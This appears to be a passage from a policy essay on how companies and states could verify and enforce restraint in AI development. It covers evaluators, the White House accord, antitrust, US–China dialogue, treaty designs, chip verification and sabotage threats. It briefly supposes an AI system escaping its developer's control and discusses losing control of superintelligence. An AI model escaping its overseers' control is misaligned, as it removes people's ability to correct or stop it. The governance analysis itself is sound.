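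For a rival, this is still a remote assurance. If an evaluator works inside B, A sees only what the evaluator reports, so A needs a reason to trust the evaluator, however good it is. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is cheating. An honest evaluator would clear B 95 percent of the time if B was complying and 10 percent of the time if B was cheating. If A is sure that the evaluator is honest, a clean report lowers its estimate of cheating to under 3 percent. If A thinks there is an even chance that the evaluator would clear B regardless, the estimate falls only to about 12 percent.

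Anthropic's rules for external reviewers show how a company might provide that reason. Reviewers and their organisations may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their success should not depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewers, who may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism. But Anthropic has to commission a review only if the trust requests one, or if a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need.

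Periodic reports may also arrive too late. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. A change made just after one report's cut-off date might not appear for seven months, which is longer than the usual gap between leading American developers. Anthropic must publish within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Outsiders could learn of other changes sooner from an embedded evaluator if it were free to warn them at any time.

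Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies settle and publish their measures, independent auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". A developer that can invite an evaluator can also ask it to leave, as Egypt did with the United Nations troops in 1967. Rivals could require the evaluator to announce any expulsion, and agree in advance that an expulsion would trigger a small penalty. They would gain even more if each could nominate one member of the evaluation team inside the other, though a developer might fear for its commercial secrets.

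### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump has adopted for AI. It calls for four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the whole system and make sure the company fixes any problems.

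The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. When officials met the companies on 3 December, they added some dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for setting up the controls.
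- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor can do the job. This is especially so because the auditor may start work a month before the standards it is supposed to check are in place. Those standards are also internal to each company, so an auditor could approve two companies that follow very different rules.

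The accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. A company could satisfy all four layers and still race its rivals, so they cannot treat a favourable audit as evidence that it is holding back. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which could later include limits on pace.

Another weakness is that the company chooses its own auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. They were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI audits require more judgment than measuring smoke, which probably makes the source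 of the auditor's pay even more important. The six signatories could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

### How companies kept their 2023 commitments

The accord has a precedent in the eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and public trust that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Nine more companies joined later. A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments.

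OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study measured public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have had good security for its weights that it preferred not to describe. Some of the commitments were vague, so the scores depend partly on how the researchers turned them into specific questions. But competitors mostly rely on public evidence too. If they could not tell whether a company was keeping its promise, the promise gave them little reason to restrain themselves. Wang and her colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

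An external auditor could help by confirming that a developer's security meets a standard, without publishing the details. The 2026 accord improves on the 2023 commitments in that respect if the auditors publish their conclusions.

### Regulators as guarantors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, could punish some broken promises. The law forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has often treated a company's breach of its own published privacy policy as deception. A first case usually ends with an order to behave differently, and the company faces heavy fines if it breaks the order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

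This would be harder to apply to a promise about pace. The FTC would have to show that a claim was misleading and that it mattered to customers, who may not care when a training run begins. Developers have also worded their promises cautiously. A company that promises to delay until it no longer believes it has a significant lead breaks that promise only if it proceeds while still believing it has one. Even a successful case could take years, far longer than the response window in an AI race.

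A statute such as Illinois's audit law could create firmer duties, because a developer can withdraw from a voluntary audit but not from one that the law requires. Amodei wants federal rules that go further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles in his second essay, published on 30 November. Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a model, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit them, and embedded evaluators would have access much like an employee's. Authorities could block training or use if a model's safeguards did not match its capabilities.

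The remaining principle is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. The wait, which regulators could extend, would give outsiders time to respond before a new model speeds up the race. If evaluators need 30 days to examine a model, a 60-day wait leaves authorities another 30 days to act. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself, which would end before a 30-day examination was complete. Work on safety and security may continue during those 14 days, but Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which research counts as safety work. An embedded evaluator with the power to refuse doubtful projects could narrow that exemption.

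### The antitrust obstacle

Developers might prefer to agree on a pace among themselves, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. A joint delay of new models could look like the output restrictions in Green and Porter's cartel. The government can sue, and so can private parties, who may recover three times their losses. When AI developers decide how openly to talk to one another, they already have to consider a lawsuit over alleged coordination.

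Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, holding that competitors cannot justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. A court might accept shared safety tests more readily than an agreed delay, since common technical standards can help customers without restricting output.

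Even a public conditional offer carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had told investors the terms on which it would end a price war with its only major rival. The FTC treated the statement as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted it. A developer that says it will slow down if others do makes a similar offer, though for a very different purpose. Each developer is safer announcing its own policy and letting others react, which may be one reason the companies have relied on separate policies rather than a contract.

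Amodei wants the US government to grant developers a waiver from antitrust rules. Altman says companies need not wait for one to start improving safety. He is right about steps that each can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, but the same does not follow for an enforceable limit on everyone's pace. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, opposes a waiver because it would let a few commercially aligned companies in one country write the rules for everyone else.

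A narrow waiver could partly answer this objection by letting developers send training plans and safety findings to an independent evaluator, who would tell the other developers only whether each company was complying. The companies would learn less about one another's products than they would in direct talks, which should reduce the danger of a cartel. A public authority could set the limit on pace after hearing from smaller developers and customers, and the waiver could expire after a year unless the government renewed it.

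## Guarantees between states that build AI

A waiver from American antitrust law would not restrain developers in China, and American developers have less reason to slow down if Chinese developers do not. An agreement between the two governments could cover both, but so far they have agreed on very little.

### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on super intelligence and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

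The dialogue commits the two governments only to exchange views, and both would notice a missed meeting. A failure to report an incident through the channel would be much harder to notice. If a Chinese AI system escaped its developer's control and Beijing didn't report it, Washington would hear nothing, just as if there had been no escape. Even if Washington found out, Beijing could argue that the event did not count as an incident. The channel may still be useful when a government wants to explain an accident before its rival mistakes it for an attack.

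In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that at their meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

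Suppose an AI system picks targets and an officer approves one every ten seconds. This satisfies the understanding as Bessent described it, because a human is involved, but the officer has no time to judge the targets. An outsider would see the resulting strikes but not who or what had chosen the targets. Either China or the United States could therefore break the understanding without the other finding out, and neither has announced a penalty for breaking it.

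The Trump administration does not want these arrangements to grow into something stronger. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Three designs for a stronger agreement

Researchers outside government have proposed much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work on AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The AI Futures Project published Plan A, the test case in Gan's model, in July 2026. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty, which would require strict oversight of any model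 trained with more than a set amount of computation.

| | Observes | Judges | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI's draft** | American and Chinese inspectors, a joint technical body, and each side's intelligence agencies | The technical body, subject to a veto by either power | Member states, with sanctions at first and sabotage as a last resort |
| **Plan A** | Each side's auditors in the other's data centres | Each government for itself | The rival, by racing again and destroying new chips |
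| **Conditional treaty** | Auditors of models, security and company governance | A network of national AI safety institutes | The network, by ordering a pause |

MIRI's draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for some near-leading models in 2025. Smaller runs of more than 10²² operations need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

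Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a hidden cluster just within the limit would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. But better training methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After two more years at that rate, the hidden cluster could match a model trained today with 10²⁴ operations in about 11 weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and inspectors would have to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

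Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council. The council approves challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site, and every member must agree to its proactive decisions. If approving an inspection counts as a proactive decision, the suspected country can block it, as Russia could block Security Council help for Ukraine. The other country could still act on its own intelligence, and the draft encourages both to keep gathering it.

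According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the response to a state moving towards superintelligence would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A state that withdrew from the treaty would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. A state leaving to race towards superintelligence would have little reason to do this, so the clause works only if the other states are ready to disable the clusters themselves.

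### Chips as hostages

Plan A also relies on the two powers to restrain each other, but by jointly controlling the supply of new chips, locating existing ones, and moving those into data centres that both sides could audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the earlier example of a country with five million chips, the missing 1.5 percent would be 75,000, more than enough for the forbidden training run that needed 50,000. But the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with such a small share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

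Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains that neither country could defend data centres so close to its rival. If the agreement collapsed, each would destroy its own chips as it left, so that the other could not seize them. These chips would be worth little to the other side, like the best of Williamson's hostages. Both countries would then rely on smaller stocks of chips that they had agreed on in advance.

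The co-author cites an estimate that an international slowdown would have about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, or nearly 7 percent a year if the risk is constant. The co-author puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or is on track to, at about 20 percent. These are personal judgements, but if they are roughly right, better inspections would not reduce the larger risk, that the slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades.

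Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this danger grows because the world keeps building chips while software progress pauses. Total computing power rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in computing power makes a runaway acceleration of AI progress about five times as fast. An acceleration that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. Gan's response window also shrinks, but far more slowly.

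Destroying the new chips is meant to solve this problem, but it would have to be very thorough. If one chip in twenty survived in 2033, the world would still have about five times as much computing power as before the hundredfold increase. If the same share survived in 2040, the world would have 500 times as much.

Plan A has no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched. That avoids the deadlock of MIRI's council, but it leaves nobody to settle a dispute about whether a suspicious training run broke the rules.

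Under the conditional treaty, a network of AI safety institutes would judge whether the risks were unacceptable and could halt development if they were. These institutes are government bodies that study and test AI models. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. China would be unlikely to accept orders from a network it does not belong to. The institutes would also have to rely on immature tests, and Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. If a government refused to carry out an order to pause, other states would have to decide how to respond.

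### What outsiders can check

A monitor has to establish that the declared chips are being used as their owner claims, and that there are no undeclared ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides ten ways of checking into three groups: those a state can use alone, those that need the other side to admit inspectors, and those that need agreements about hardware.

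A state can monitor AI computing in other countries by looking for large data centres in satellite and thermal images, estimating their power use, following chip sales and recruiting informants. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants US intelligence agencies to develop such methods, which work best on large sites. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, says that about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that states could declare.

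None of this shows what the chips are computing. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, because the technical alternatives are at an early stage. They also think neither power would trust the other's voluntary declarations, since each would assume the other was hiding chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, gives a shorter timeline for hardware to help, concluding that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install special-purpose devices in the data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that could process secret information without revealing it. For example, it could rerun a sample of the work recorded by the devices and report only whether the results matched what the owner had declared.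 Kokotajlo thinks the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

The Oxford report is much less optimistic about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where detailed rules would face severe political obstacles. A government might let a rival see a data centre's power supply but refuse to let it inspect targeting software. The Shenzhen understanding therefore covers some of the activity that is hardest to verify. The two governments have announced no limits on large training runs, which would be easier to check.

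### Who could be the guarantor

A suitable guarantor would have a stake in protecting both powers, some means of hurting either one, and the consent of both.

An international body might be able to secure access for the first inspectors. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), from its scientific advisers, describes trusted verification as potentially one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. But when the IAEA finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the state to the Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. A similar body for AI could monitor states and judge their compliance, but it would have to rely on the states most likely to need punishing to enforce its findings. The United States also opposes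 the idea. Trump said in Shenzhen that the country rejects "any form of globalist regulation", though he might more readily accept a body that only checked a bilateral agreement.

Middle powers, such as Canada, Brazil or Indonesia, have a stronger interest of their own, because an AI catastrophe would harm them too and they have little prospect of winning the race. But they control little of the technology. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Middle powers could restrict market access or refuse to host data centres, but many of the richest are American allies and would find it much easier to punish China than the United States.

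The published plans do not give middle powers much authority. In Plan A, other countries follow the rules in return for a share of the benefits, but have little or no vote. Even Mongolia and Canada, which would host the data centres, would not decide when to destroy them. A coalition that included friends of both powers could still supply inspectors. China would find it more credible if it included members China had nominated, and each of the two powers could veto individual inspectors but not cancel the inspection.

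States that control chip supply look like the strongest candidates for guarantor because the supply chain is narrow. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and an American one dominate the market for a crucial type of memory. A government could therefore stop deliveries without deploying troops.

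However, an embargo stops new chips but leaves the old ones running. Suppose a country has five million chips and buys 100,000 more each month. If an embargo began on the day the country started to cheat, the country would have 5 million chips after six months instead of 5.6 million, or about 11 percent fewer. That might deter a slow violation, but it would do little against a breakout that succeeded within those six months. The threat would be stronger if the chips needed regular approval to keep working, as in the hardware schemes described earlier.

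The suppliers would also struggle to be impartial. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support, so they could lose far more than sales by cutting off the United States. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would not accept its government as a guarantor. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so China would lose less from a further cut than a country with full access would. China is also trying to build its own supply chain, and success would weaken the threat further. *Introducing Plan A* treats the supplier countries as places the two powers can simply instruct, calling them "client states kept on very short leashes".

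Taiwan could still help in a smaller role. It is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories. Inspectors there could count every chip that left, which would help both powers even if Taiwan never had to punish either.

### Can any outsider coerce a great power?

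Sceptics can argue that looking for a guarantor is pointless, because no outsider can force the United States or China to do anything. Both have nuclear weapons and huge economies, and the outsider in the earlier example of pivotal deterrence had to be strong enough to reverse the outcome of a war.

Outsiders can sometimes change a government's choice without winning a war. Losing access to several important markets might outweigh a gain from cheating as small as the one in Gan's example. But if a government expects cheating to bring lasting control over its rivals, the gain may exceed anything outsiders can take away. Middle powers are therefore more useful against small violations and evasions than against a breakout.

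### Whether shared danger is enough

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) suggest that states may not need much enforcement. The usual argument for racing is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a race could provoke a rival to attack first, and losing control of such a powerful system would be disastrous for the country that built it. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a few people enough power to threaten democracy at home. They conclude that both countries should prefer mutual restraint to winning the race.

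They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the stag hunt described earlier. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability x expects 10x from holding back and 1 + x from racing, so holding back is better if x is more than 1/9. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, racing is better however much a country trusts its rival.

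Verification can then work without a separate penalty, because each country holds back knowing that the other would see it cheat and start racing too. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh the fear of destruction, so they trust inspectors more than promises to punish. If they are right, an international body that could observe but not punish would provide most of what is needed to keep countries from racing.

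Their own example shows how easily this could fail. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will build it. Inspections that lowered the chance of China building it to 5 percent would reverse that decision. But if the leaders saw only a 2 percent chance of losing control, they would build it even with those inspections.

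The argument therefore depends on what leaders believe about the danger. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said some bad elements need watching. A government that expects to stay in control might value winning alone at 12 instead of 2, which would turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

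Katzke and Futerman also expect that inspectors can tell superintelligence projects from ordinary commercial AI, especially if states keep such training apart from military computing. That seems optimistic as long as companies use the same kinds of chips and many of the same methods for both.

### Threats of sabotage

Each power could also threaten to sabotage its rival's AI projects if the rival seemed close to a decisive lead. Some strategists call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state might corrupt a training run through a cyberattack or, if that failed, bomb a data centre. Such threats need no outside guarantor, and the state making them has a strong interest in carrying them out because its own survival may be at stake.

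Sabotage could fail if the project was well hidden or spread across many sites, and it could also start a war. Katzke and Futerman warn that a government might attack because it believes it could keep the conflict limited. Plan A is meant to reduce this risk by putting the data centres where their owners would destroy them without a fight.

Weak monitoring makes the threat less believable too. Suppose A would lose 20 if B gained a decisive lead. Sabotage would certainly stop B, but it carries a 30 percent chance of a war in which A would lose 40. The expected loss from sabotage is then 12, so A should act only if it thinks B is more than 60 percent likely to be attempting a breakout. If A's estimate is 50 percent, B can carry on. If a false alarm raises the estimate to 80 percent, A attacks a country that may have kept its word.

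Rivals who rely on sabotage would therefore still benefit from outside inspectors. If inspectors trusted by both sides could reach a suspected site within a day, they could show A that the alarm was false before A attacked. If B refused to admit them, A would have more reason to believe the alarm, though B might only be protecting other secrets.
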